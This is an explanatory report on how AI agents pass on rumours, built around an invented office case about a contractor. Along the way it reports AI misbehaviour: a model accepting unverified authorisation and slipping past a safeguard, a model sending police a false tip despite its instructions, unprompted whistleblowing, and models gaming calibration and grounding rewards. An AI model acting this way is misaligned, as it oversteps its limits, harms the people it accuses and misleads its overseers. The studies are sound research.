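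Adding a note that Alice's clearance was unverified did not work reliably. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted a request when the memory was false and how often it needlessly escalated one when the memory was correct.

| Model, with an "unverified" note | Wrong grants | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
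| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

Without the note, every model had a wrong-grant rate of 77% and made no needless escalations. The note therefore did not reduce wrong grants by GPT-4o mini and Qwen, and it made Haiku escalate most of the requests it should have decided itself.

Kwon also told the agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero, but the agents escalated every request, even when the memory was right. They had no other information about Alice's clearance, so they could only rely on the memory or escalate.

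With access to an authoritative staff directory, three models made every decision correctly and escalated nothing, even though the memory still described Alice as an admin. They also succeeded with the plain version of the memory, so the improvement came from the directory and not from the warning. Kwon made the directory always correct, so the test doesn't show what happens when both records are out of date.

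Keeping any hedge or attribution in the record also helped. When Kwon told the extraction model to do this, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that deserved confidence. A labelled record should therefore put the doubt in the claim itself. "Sam heard that a client dropped Marek" is safer than "A client dropped Marek" with "rumour" in a separate field, because an agent may ignore the field.

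These scenarios were all constructed, so they show what the models did with particular sentences and requests, not how often agents in real offices grant access by mistake.

### Checks before acting

An agent should first look for a record that doesn't depend on the claim. For Alice this is the staff directory. For Marek it could be a reference from the client, or his invoices and timesheets if he has worked for the firm before. A second memory entry made from Priya's message doesn't count. If the independent record settles the question, the agent should decide from that record and use the rumour only as a reason to look.

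An agent should check relayed permission in the same way. If Priya writes "Jo has approved dropping Marek", the agent should look for Jo's approval before it cancels anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "accepting unverifiable authorization" as a form of misbehaviour, and reports that Mythos 5.1 does this somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's monitoring also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, which is a kind of upgrading.

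If the records don't settle it, the agent can ask the person concerned, provided this is fair and safe. A request such as "Please send the timesheets for your last contract" lets Marek clear himself without hearing an accusation, especially if every contractor gets the same request. The agent shouldn't contact him if he might destroy evidence or work out who talked about him and retaliate. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the agent may also need Jo's approval before contacting him.

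When a decision could seriously harm someone, the agent should leave it to a person and explain what information is missing. A manager who reads "I have one rumour about Marek's invoices and no reference from the client" knows what to get, whereas she would have to guess from "Marek's application needs review". The agent should not send her every small decision, though. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything automatically.

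While it waits, the agent should prefer steps it can undo. It might keep Marek's application open for another week, or give Alice access to one file until the end of the day. But Marek may not be able to undo the effects of a step the firm can reverse. If he turns down other work while the firm delays, reopening his application won't bring that work back, so the agent should set a deadline for the check and tell him when to expect an answer.

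### Agents that report wrongdoing unasked

Suppose the agent believes the rumour and emails the tax authority about Marek. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from Agrawal and colleagues that counts this as whistleblowing. The definition covers any attempt by a model to send information outside the conversation when the user has neither requested nor confirmed it, so an unprompted email to the firm's own compliance team also counts.

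OpenAI forbids its models to whistleblow, but the company monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Anthropic also reports users in some cases. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a Florida woman faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas and the company, not the model, reported her.

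Anthropic counts it as misaligned behaviour when a model, unprompted, leaks information to expose wrongdoing or contacts third parties without the user's approval. Its system card describes about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one AI system probes the model's behaviour and another scores it. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't measure how often Claude would report someone in real use.

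#### The case for allowing it

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that agents sometimes have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the companies that make or deploy them. Users can't see what happens inside a company's software, and regulators often can't either. For example, earlier studies found that websites collected data from visitors who had refused consent. An agent inside the consent software could notice this and alert the company, then an auditor, and eventually the regulator.

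They reject what they call "random snitching". In their design, a report normally goes to internal compliance, and it goes to an independent auditor or regulator only if the matter is urgent or compliance fails to act. Before opening an investigation, the system checks that the agent had legitimate access to the information, that the allegation is serious and coherent, and that no reliable evidence contradicts it. The system replaces the reporter's name with a pseudonym and treats disclosures through other channels as breaches of secrecy.

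The rumour about Marek could pass the last of these checks, because it is coherent and the firm has no evidence about his invoices either way. The check only filters claims before an investigation, but an investigation can itself harm someone. The design is also limited to reports about the company behind the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues treat disclosures about users as a separate confidentiality problem, and their rules give the agent no authority to report an outside contractor.

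#### The case against

An agent sees only part of what happens in an office and is easy to mislead. In Kwon's tests, a sentence falsely attributed to the system of record was enough to change a decision. If agents could contact the police, somebody with a grudge could plant a similar sentence about Marek and let the agent make the accusation.

Widely used models could also produce many false reports even if they were rarely wrong. Suppose a model handles a million business conversations, 100 of which contain evidence of serious fraud. If it reports 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it makes 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its reports are right. Human review before a report leaves the firm could remove many of the false ones, but the reviewers would need better evidence than the model had.

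In October 2026 an Anthropic model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing to police in Philadelphia, according to an AFP story quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Its instructions barred it from logging in, buying things, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but it still sent the tip. The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. A builder who doesn't want an agent to contact the police should block it from doing so, because the agent may not classify a tip as destructive.

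A complete ban also has a drawback, since an agent might see strong evidence of a serious crime and tell nobody who could stop it. But hearsay about a contractor is much weaker evidence. The agent can raise the matter with Jo, refuse to help conceal anything, and use an internal reporting channel if the firm has authorised one. Some people want AI agents to report more, at least about one another. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes a new hotline that encourages them to do so.

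### When accounts conflict

Suppose Jo asks for a reference, and somebody at the client's office writes that the firm let Marek go over a late delivery. The AI's memory now holds two explanations for the end of his contract. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 541 cases in which the memories didn't support a single answer to test how models handle conflicts like this. In 227 of them, different sources disagreed.

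Models were better at noticing a conflict than at deciding what to do about it. Each response could earn up to 20 points, and the best of five models averaged less than 15 even when it had all the relevant memories. Every model scored lowest on asking for the information that would resolve the conflict. So a model might describe both accounts of Marek's contract and still recommend against hiring him, without suggesting that Jo ask the client about the invoices.

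Simple rules did badly because they always require the assistant to choose one account. If the assistant trusted the latest account, Anna could override the client by repeating Sam's story a day later. If it went with the majority, three colleagues who had all heard the story from Sam would outvote the one person who worked for the client. Always trusting the client would be better here, but a client in a dispute with Marek might have its own reasons to blame him.

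Yang and colleagues instead had the model choose an action before writing its answer. It could commit to an answer, make its advice conditional, ask a question, verify a fact, defer the decision or try something reversible. They told it to take the least cautious action that the evidence justified, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. For Marek, this would mean asking the client directly whether it had any concerns about his invoices.

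The method better matched the confidence of the advice to the evidence in all three models tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro improved little overall because it left out more relevant information. Some improvement was to be expected, since the scoring rewards asking questions and giving conditional advice, and the method offers both as options.

The model can use this method only if both accounts are still in memory. If the memory system kept Sam's story and dropped the client's, the model couldn't notice that the two accounts conflicted. Letta, a memory system, preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, mem0 in 69.1%, and two other systems in less than half.

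### Correcting the claim

Suppose the assistant told Jo the rumour on 20 October and she postponed her decision. On 2 November Sam writes that he had confused Marek with another contractor. This removes the only reason to suspect Marek, so the chance that he pads invoices returns to the 5% assumed for any contractor. Two days later the client confirms by letter that it checked and accepted all his invoices, and that it ended the contract over a late delivery. The assistant should record Sam's retraction separately from the client's letter, because only the letter is evidence that the story is false.

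#### Finding everything that used it

The software then needs to find everything that came from the rumour, including the entry under Marek's name, any summary that mentions concerns about him, the answer to Jo, notes passed to other agents, and any action such as delaying an application. Correcting only the original entry isn't enough. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), answers were 99.6% accurate after a full correction, but only 90.7% accurate when a conclusion drawn from the fact before it was corrected stayed in memory.

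Some conclusions still hold after a claim behind them is corrected. The assistant may have noted that Jo should ask Marek for references, both because of the rumour and because the firm asks every new contractor for them. The assistant should then remove the rumour as a reason but keep the advice, since the firm's policy still supports it.

#### Correcting the stored record

Telling an agent in conversation that a claim was wrong may do little if the claim stays in its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested this with two agent systems that save what users tell them. The table gives the paper's figures for how often the systems' later work in the same subject area went wrong after two turns of each kind of correction.

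| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Taking the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Editing the stored notes | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Downgrading the status of the stored claims | 27.8% | 29.4% |

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) likewise finds that repairing the memory works better than repairing the conversation alone, and that repairing both nearly stops an error from spreading. The assistant should therefore correct Marek's entry and add the correction to any ongoing conversation about him.

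An update can fix one part of a false record and miss another. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory said the agent was in a bathroom with a pot of an unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. An update corrected the room but not the pot's contents, and the recorded room later became wrong again. An update to Marek's entry could similarly remove the claim about padded invoices but leave a note that he is "under review". After a correction, someone should search for every part of the old story, and search again after the next few updates.

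#### Keeping the withdrawn claim

If the firm deleted the rumour completely and Anna repeated it next month, the assistant would have no record that Sam had withdrawn it and might store it as a new report. The firm should usually keep the claim marked as false, with the reason and the date, unless it is legally required to erase it. It can restrict this record to the software that checks incoming claims, so that the assistant doesn't repeat the accusation whenever someone mentions Marek.

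Given how agents treated Kwon's "unverified" notes, the correction should be in the same sentence as the claim. The entry could read, "Sam's story that a client dropped Marek for padding invoices was false. The client confirmed on 4 November that it accepted all his invoices." Keeping the flat accusation and adding the word "withdrawn" after it would be riskier. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) shows that even correct labels don't guarantee a correct answer, so the firm should test the correction by asking the assistant about Marek.

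The entry should also link to the original messages and the client's letter. Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) finds that a memory can be corrected only if it has kept the source from which a model can work out the answer again. Other evidence also limits the damage if a false entry survives. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that inserting false values into an agent's memory raised its failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or images did.

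#### Telling Jo

The correction should follow the same path as the rumour. The assistant's log shows that it told Jo on 20 October, so it should write to her without waiting for her to ask about Marek again:

"The rumour I told you on 20 October, that a client had dropped Marek for padding invoices, was wrong. Sam had confused him with somebody else, and the client has confirmed that it accepted all of Marek's invoices. It ended the contract over a late delivery. The other two colleagues had heard the story from Sam, so their reports don't count against Marek either. Have you told anyone else about the rumour, or made any decision because of it?"

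The message doesn't name the contractor Sam had in mind, because naming them would start a new rumour with no better evidence. It mentions the late delivery because Jo is still deciding whether to hire Marek and he can give her his side.

Priya, Anna and the other colleague need the correction too, since any of them might repeat the story. So does every agent that received the story. If one of them put Marek's application on hold, it should now lift the hold. The log doesn't record whom Jo told over lunch, so the assistant asks her. If the assistant had never told Jo the rumour, it shouldn't send her the correction.

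## Training models to relay faithfully

Correcting Marek's record deals with one rumour. A developer could prevent many more by training models not to make claims sound more certain when passing them on, but much of the usual training encourages the opposite.

### Why ordinary training favours upgrading

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

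Short, fluent summaries tend to score well. "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices" is about half as long as a version that mentions Priya and Sam, and a grader who hasn't read Priya's message can't tell that anything is missing.

Many developers grade answers with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models score a wrong answer higher when it is stated directly than when it expresses uncertainty. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A correction reduced this bias in every reward model tested.

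Right-or-wrong marking has a similar effect. Suppose a test asks who told Sam the story, and the model thinks there is a one in ten chance that it was Anna. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, "Anna" earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under such marking, admitting doubt is never the best answer, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

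Scoring models only on how many questions they get right can make a less reliable model look better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

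Their remedy is to state the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one and "I don't know" earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also score the model's stated confidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

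In the earlier example of five colleagues repeating one report about a contractor, the accusation had a 17% chance of being true, but counting the reports as independent gave 98%. Stating 98% brings a squared-error penalty of almost zero if the accusation is true and 0.96 if it is false. Since it is false 83% of the time, the average penalty is about 0.80. Stating 17% brings a penalty of 0.69 if the accusation is true and 0.03 if it is false, which averages about 0.14.

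If a claim has a 17% chance of being true, a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating 17%. In general, if the chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The model's answer affects only the first term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. However, small errors add little to the penalty. Stating 0% would give an average penalty of 0.17, just 0.03 more than stating 17%, so the score does little to train a model to distinguish a weak rumour from an impossible one.

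#### Combining confidence with correctness

A model trained on the Brier score alone could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average if the model states *p* as its confidence. For the contractor, "he didn't pad his invoices, 83% confident" scores 0.69 and "he did, 17% confident" scores 0.03. The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

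The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. For each question, the model reasoned, gave an answer and stated its confidence. A program compared the answer with the correct one and calculated the reward. The table compares this method with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

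| Training | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct on six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, while ordinary training worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions. But a model can have a low calibration error without giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error. On HotpotQA, the trained model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

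A model can exploit the reward if its two parts are poorly balanced. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations allow this. If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, for example, a model that gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right and honestly reports 30% confidence gets −0.12 on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The paper reports that models trained on such rewards sometimes did exploit them.

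Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to be less confident. A developer might want that bias when a model relays accusations, although the experiments used mathematics and general knowledge. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the combined reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

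#### Scoring what the reader believes

An earlier method scored a reader's confidence instead of the model's. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled many paragraphs on the same subject from Llama 2 7B. Another model merged them into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The researchers trained Llama to write such paragraphs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when a reader relying on its text gave a high probability to the right answer to a related question.

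The resulting model was about as accurate as models trained only for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated. The improvement carried over to biographies, which weren't part of the training. This goal suits Jo's case, because the harm to Marek depends on what she comes to believe. But the model wrote the biographies from what it had learned in training rather than from what somebody had told it.

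Liu and Cohan found that models use hedges inconsistently, so training a model to state accurate confidence numbers doesn't settle which words it should use. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this with a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means 20% to 30% confidence and "possible" means 40% to 55%. Its training examples add the matching phrase to each answer without changing the answer's claims.

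All the methods that reward correct answers require knowing which answers are correct, and a firm seldom finds out whether its rumours were true. The rumours it resolves are probably the serious ones that somebody investigated. A model trained on those could learn the wrong estimate of how often everyday gossip is true.

### Why calibration is not enough

The Brier score doesn't measure whether a report represents its source accurately. "Priya saw the padded invoices, but I think there is only a 14% chance that Marek is guilty" would score as well as an accurate report, although it misreports what Priya said.

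To catch this, training needs a second reward that compares the answer with Priya's message. The grader would check whether the answer names the right source, says how she knows and still presents the claim as a rumour. These checks wouldn't depend on whether Marek padded his invoices, so a developer could use messages about rumours that nobody ever resolved.

No published method seems to train a model specifically to relay one person's claims about another. The design described here is therefore inferred from work on related tasks, such as answering trivia questions and summarising documents.

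#### Paired examples

A developer can write each claim in two versions. In one, Priya passes on Sam's rumour about Marek. In the other, the client's accountant writes that she checked the invoices and found padding. Jo asks the same question in both. The model should report the first as a rumour and the second as the accountant's finding, without adding doubts she didn't express. A model that hedges everything fails on the second version, and one that states everything as fact fails on the first, so neither can score more than half.

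The penalties needn't be equal. If the penalty for presenting a rumour as checked is three times the penalty for needlessly hedging a checked claim, a model should present a claim as checked only when it is more than 75% sure that somebody checked it. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%.

Some of the rumours in the training examples should be true, and some of the checks should reach the wrong conclusion. Otherwise the model might learn to guess whether a rumour is true, when the reward is supposed to measure whether it reported the evidence correctly.

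#### The closest experiment

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to credit a source only when it had affected their answer. Each question came with a suggested answer from the user, a retrieved passage, a software tool or another AI. The model answered, then added a line naming what it had relied on, or "none".

To check that line, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They concluded that the suggestion had mattered if the model then gave the suggested answer at most once, and that it hadn't if the model gave that answer at least three times. They corrected the last line where it was wrong and trained the model on the result. The table shows the effect on user suggestions for Qwen3-8B.

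| Method | Failed to credit a suggestion that mattered | Credited a suggestion that didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 1% |
| An instruction that stated the rule | 96% | 3% |
| Training to mention the source in its reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Training on randomly shuffled labels | 78% | 22% |
| Training on correct labels | 14% | 14% |

Training the model on both kinds of example greatly reduced one error without causing much of the other. The result for shuffled labels shows that the model hadn't merely learned to fill in the line. Training it to mention the source in its private reasoning didn't help, because it still didn't mention the source in its answer. A developer should therefore score the text that Jo will read.

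Larger models also need this training. When a suggestion changed their answer, nine of eleven leading models credited it at most 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

The training didn't carry over well to every kind of source. After training only on user suggestions, Qwen3-8B became worse at crediting software tools. Even after training on all four kinds of source, the two Qwen3 models credited another AI in only 8% to 9% of the cases where its answer had mattered and a second source disagreed with it. Training barely improved how the models credited notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A firm that keeps its memory entries there, or has agents that brief one another, would need to include examples of those cases in training.

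The questions were trivia and exam questions. Also, Jo could read a line that truthfully names Priya and still not learn that Priya was repeating a rumour. The experiment makes it plausible that paired examples would work for a claim's status, but doesn't test this.

### How a model could game the fidelity reward

A reward for fidelity can also produce useless answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, and rewarded it according to the share of its sentences that a checking program marked as supported by the passages. The table shows what the model learned, with and without two common safeguards.

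| Training | Words per answer | Text copied from the passages | Sentences that added nothing to the question | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for departing from the original model | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the support reward alone, the model raised its score from 87.1 to 98.9 by writing very short answers and copying most of their text. The answers also contained the correct information less often. Each safeguard reduced the copying but led to more refusals and empty sentences.

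Pham and colleagues solved this by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence earned credit only if the model hadn't copied it, it added information beyond the question, and the passages supported it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the models typically had a 38% lower error rate in their own sentences and wrote 46% more supported ones.

Relaying Priya's message differs in that copying her whole sentence would be a good way to preserve the claim's status. The greater danger is an answer such as "Priya mentioned Marek", which her message supports but which tells Jo nothing useful. The reward should therefore require the answer to state the accusation, its source and its status.

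*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) uses a similar precaution when training a model on pairs of summaries. It labels the better-supported summary as the better one only if both cover a comparable amount of information, so a summary can't be labeled better for being shorter or vaguer.

Refusals need separate scoring because the assistant should sometimes withhold a rumour. A developer could score the decision to share or withhold it against the firm's policy, then score the wording only where the policy allows sharing. The checking program also needs testing on hearsay, because it might accept Priya's message as support for stating the accusation as fact.

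### Citations and compulsory fields

Researchers have done much more work on teaching models to cite documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on text that refers to its evidence. Three quarters dealt with citations and 13% with quotations. Only 45% of the papers involved any training, usually on worked examples. The review covers papers collected in February 2025, before most of the reinforcement-learning work described here.

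*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites. The model searches, reads candidates and chooses one, and it earns a reward only if the passage cites that paper. A developer could similarly reward an assistant for tracing the story about Marek back to Priya's message. This would teach the assistant to find the source, but not to keep "Sam had heard" in its answer.

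Training can also require models to cite their sources. *RSAT* (2026) trains models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning. A second model estimates whether those cells support the step, and a step with no citation scores zero for faithfulness. Models lose points for citing every cell to be safe, and the penalty for breaking the required format outweighs the rest of the score.

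For Jo's assistant, the required format could use the same fields as the stored record. Software could reject any answer with an empty field, and otherwise use the fields to build the sentence that Jo reads. To discourage guessing, the training should give "not named" full marks when the message names nobody, and penalize an invented name more than a missing one.

### Giving sources a reason to be accurate

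The methods so far are meant to make the model accurate. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, also try to give the people who write its sources a reason to be accurate. Their system is for search engines that summarise several web pages, whose writers want to be included in the summary.

To judge a page, the system drafts a summary from the other pages and splits it into claims. It records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. A page gains points for agreeing with others about the same claim and loses points for matching them across unrelated claims, so a page that supports every claim gains nothing overall. The system drops pages with low scores and writes the final summary from the rest.

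Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a page's author gets the highest expected score by checking the facts and reporting them truthfully. In their experiments, their method's summaries were more accurate and harder to manipulate than those from methods based on majority opinion.

The proof assumes that pages agree only because they are responding to the same facts. Priya, Anna and their colleague agree because they all heard Sam's story. The system could therefore give the three of them high scores and leave out the client who contradicts them. It also needs many claims to judge each source reliably, and an office may have only one rumour from Priya. Priya also may not want to appear in an answer to her manager, so the promise of being included might not encourage her to check her facts. The method is better suited to public reviews of contractors, provided the reviewers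 write independently.

### Training, prompting and system design

Instructing a model takes much less work than training it, and it helps to some extent. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether models preserve uncertainty about diagnoses when they summarise clinical notes. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved it for 43% of the diagnoses it kept, and a more guarded prompt raised this to 63%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 46% to 63% and gpt-oss-120b from 44% to 56%. In most of the remaining errors, the model turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) also finds that instructions reduce such changes without eliminating them, and that in medical text the changes accumulate when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output.

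Instructions can also backfire. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to credit only information that had changed its answer, it failed to credit 41% of the suggestions that mattered, up from 19% without the instruction. Training reduced the share it missed to 6%.

System design can prevent some errors whatever the model has learned. Software can keep Priya's original message, check quotations against it and block an answer that has no source. A careful model can record its verdict on the sources for weaker models, as in LaunderBench. Labelled fields help preserve a claim's status when a text is shortened, as Kwon found. None of these measures requires retraining, so they are available to the many firms that can't retrain the model they use.

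Training is more useful where the software has no rule to apply. Priya might mention Marek in a long message about office furniture, and the model would have to notice that the remark is hearsay before any program could check its source field. A company whose models serve thousands of firms also can't assume that each firm has built a careful record.

A single firm should build the record and the checks first, then improve the instructions, and consider training only for the errors that remain. It should keep the checks after training, because the trained Qwen3-8B still gave or withheld credit wrongly in about one case in six across six kinds of information.

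## Testing whether a system relays faithfully

A firm that has improved its records, instructions or model needs to know whether Jo now gets better answers. It can test this with invented claims, because the tester decides exactly who saw what. Nobody knows that about old office rumours, so they are little help. Marek's case can't settle the question either, because one good answer may be luck.

### Building the test

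The tester starts by inventing people and claims about them. A model may already have read about real people, and a file of false accusations against them could do harm if it leaked. To check that the claims are new to the model, the tester can ask about each one without supplying any messages. Jiao and colleagues did this for LaunderBench with 19 models and 1,900 questions. Only 11 answers appeared to match the right answer, and nine of those just shared a common word with it.

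The tester then writes an answer key recording where each claim actually came from and how sure each person was. The key's terms need careful definitions. An early version of Jiao and colleagues' instructions counted a report as first-hand whenever a specific named person had passed it on, which would include most office rumours. Models that followed this definition labelled hearsay as testimony and looked worse than they were, until the researchers asked instead whether the teller had witnessed the event.

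Each unverified claim needs a verified control. In the paired training examples, for instance, one version has Priya's rumour and the other has the accountant's own finding. The two messages should match in length and tone so that they differ mainly in their evidence. The claims should also vary, and a set might include missed deadlines, false qualifications and promotions.

The tester then puts the messages into the system that staff actually use, with its own memory, handoffs and standing instructions, and asks Jo's question. The system also needs a normal load of other messages. When Kwon first tested memory shortening, he gave the model one sentence at a time and found no difference between formats. The notes averaged 60 characters and the stored versions 90, so the model hadn't needed to drop anything.

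The tester shouldn't ask for care that Jo wouldn't ask for. LaunderBench's usual prompt included instructions to state how well established the answer was and to be accurate about the evidence. Without those instructions, GPT-4o-mini missed an explicit warning on one of the pages in 28 of 100 cases, up from 4.

Saving the text at every step lets a tester find where an error began. If Jo's answer presents the rumour as fact, the tester can check whether the memory entry, the briefing or the final draft was the first to do so. FACTWASH, Kwon's software for checking stored memories, can trace a series of rewrites in this way. If it can't match a rewrite to its source, it marks the rewrite as uncheckable, because passing it could hide an error.

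The tester should write down what result would count as a pass before the first run. The tester should also hold back a second set of claims until the builders have finished improving the system, or the builders may fix only the phrases they have seen.

### What to measure

One reader sees only the claim and the final answer, and decides whether the answer states the claim as fact, qualifies it or omits it. "The client's accountant found that Marek padded invoices" counts as stating the claim as fact, because it names the source without adding doubt. Someone else then compares the names in the answer with the key.

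| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Upgrading rate | The share of unverified claims that the answer presents as better supported than they were |
| Wrong-source rate | The share of relayed claims that the answer attributes to somebody who didn't make them |
| Wrong-subject rate | The share of relayed claims that the answer attaches to the wrong person |
| Dropped-claim rate | The share of claims that the answer should have included but left out |
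| Discrimination | The share of verified claims stated as fact, minus the share of unverified claims stated as fact |

The wrong-subject rate means little unless the test includes people who are easy to confuse, such as two contractors called Marek. The dropped-claim rate should cover only claims the firm's policy allows the assistant to share, or the test will penalise the assistant for keeping a confidence.

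A system that relays almost nothing can have a low upgrading rate simply because it has few chances to upgrade anything. Kwon found the same problem when using FACTWASH to score memory systems, so he reports the share of flagged entries together with the share that the software couldn't check and the share of sources for which the system stored nothing.

The tester should also count details that nobody supplied, such as a sum of money. A person may have to do the counting, because an optional FACTWASH check for unsupported additions found only 8 of 27 invented or inferred entries, and 6 of its 14 alarms were false.

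### Three systems compared

Suppose a firm tests three systems on 100 pairs, and that stating a rumour as fact is the only kind of upgrading that occurs.

| System | Unverified claims stated as fact (of 100) | Verified claims stated as fact (of 100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| C | 5 | 90 | 0.85 |

B never states a rumour as fact, so it is the best system by upgrading rate alone. But it also fails to state 80 of the 100 verified claims as fact. If B hedges all of those, Jo learns very little from its hedges. It hedges 100 unverified claims and 80 verified ones, so a hedge multiplies the odds that a claim is unverified by only 1.25. If C hedges every claim it doesn't state as fact, it hedges 95 unverified claims and 10 verified ones, so a hedge multiplies those odds by 9.5.

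Discrimination gives equal weight to an upgraded rumour and a needlessly hedged fact, but a firm may consider one worse than the other. A upgrades 60 rumours, and B needlessly hedges 80 facts, so B is better than A if upgrading is more than one and a third times as bad as needless hedging. That weighting seems reasonable when the claims are accusations. But the firm would prefer B to C only if it considered upgrading more than 14 times as bad.

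A system could also get a perfect discrimination score by stating every verified claim and omitting every rumour. That may be the right policy for some firms, but it isn't faithful relaying, and only the dropped-claim rate would reveal the omissions.

With 100 pairs, the rates are also uncertain. For 5 upgrades in 100, the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) is about 2% to 11%. For none in 100, it is zero to about 4%. So the test doesn't clearly establish that B upgrades less often than C. The gap between 20 and 90 verified claims, however, is far too large to be chance. With 50 upgrades in 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 7%.

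### What existing attribution tests measure

Researchers have many ways to test whether a model's text matches its sources. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 measures and 11 benchmarks in the work they reviewed. One of the best-known frameworks, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS, 2023), tests whether an identified source supports a statement, so that a reader could accept the statement with "according to this source" in front of it. ALCE (2023) scores long answers for correctness and citation quality. CiteEval (2025) assesses citations in finer detail, and TROVE (2025) traces sentences back to source sentences and classifies the relationship between them.

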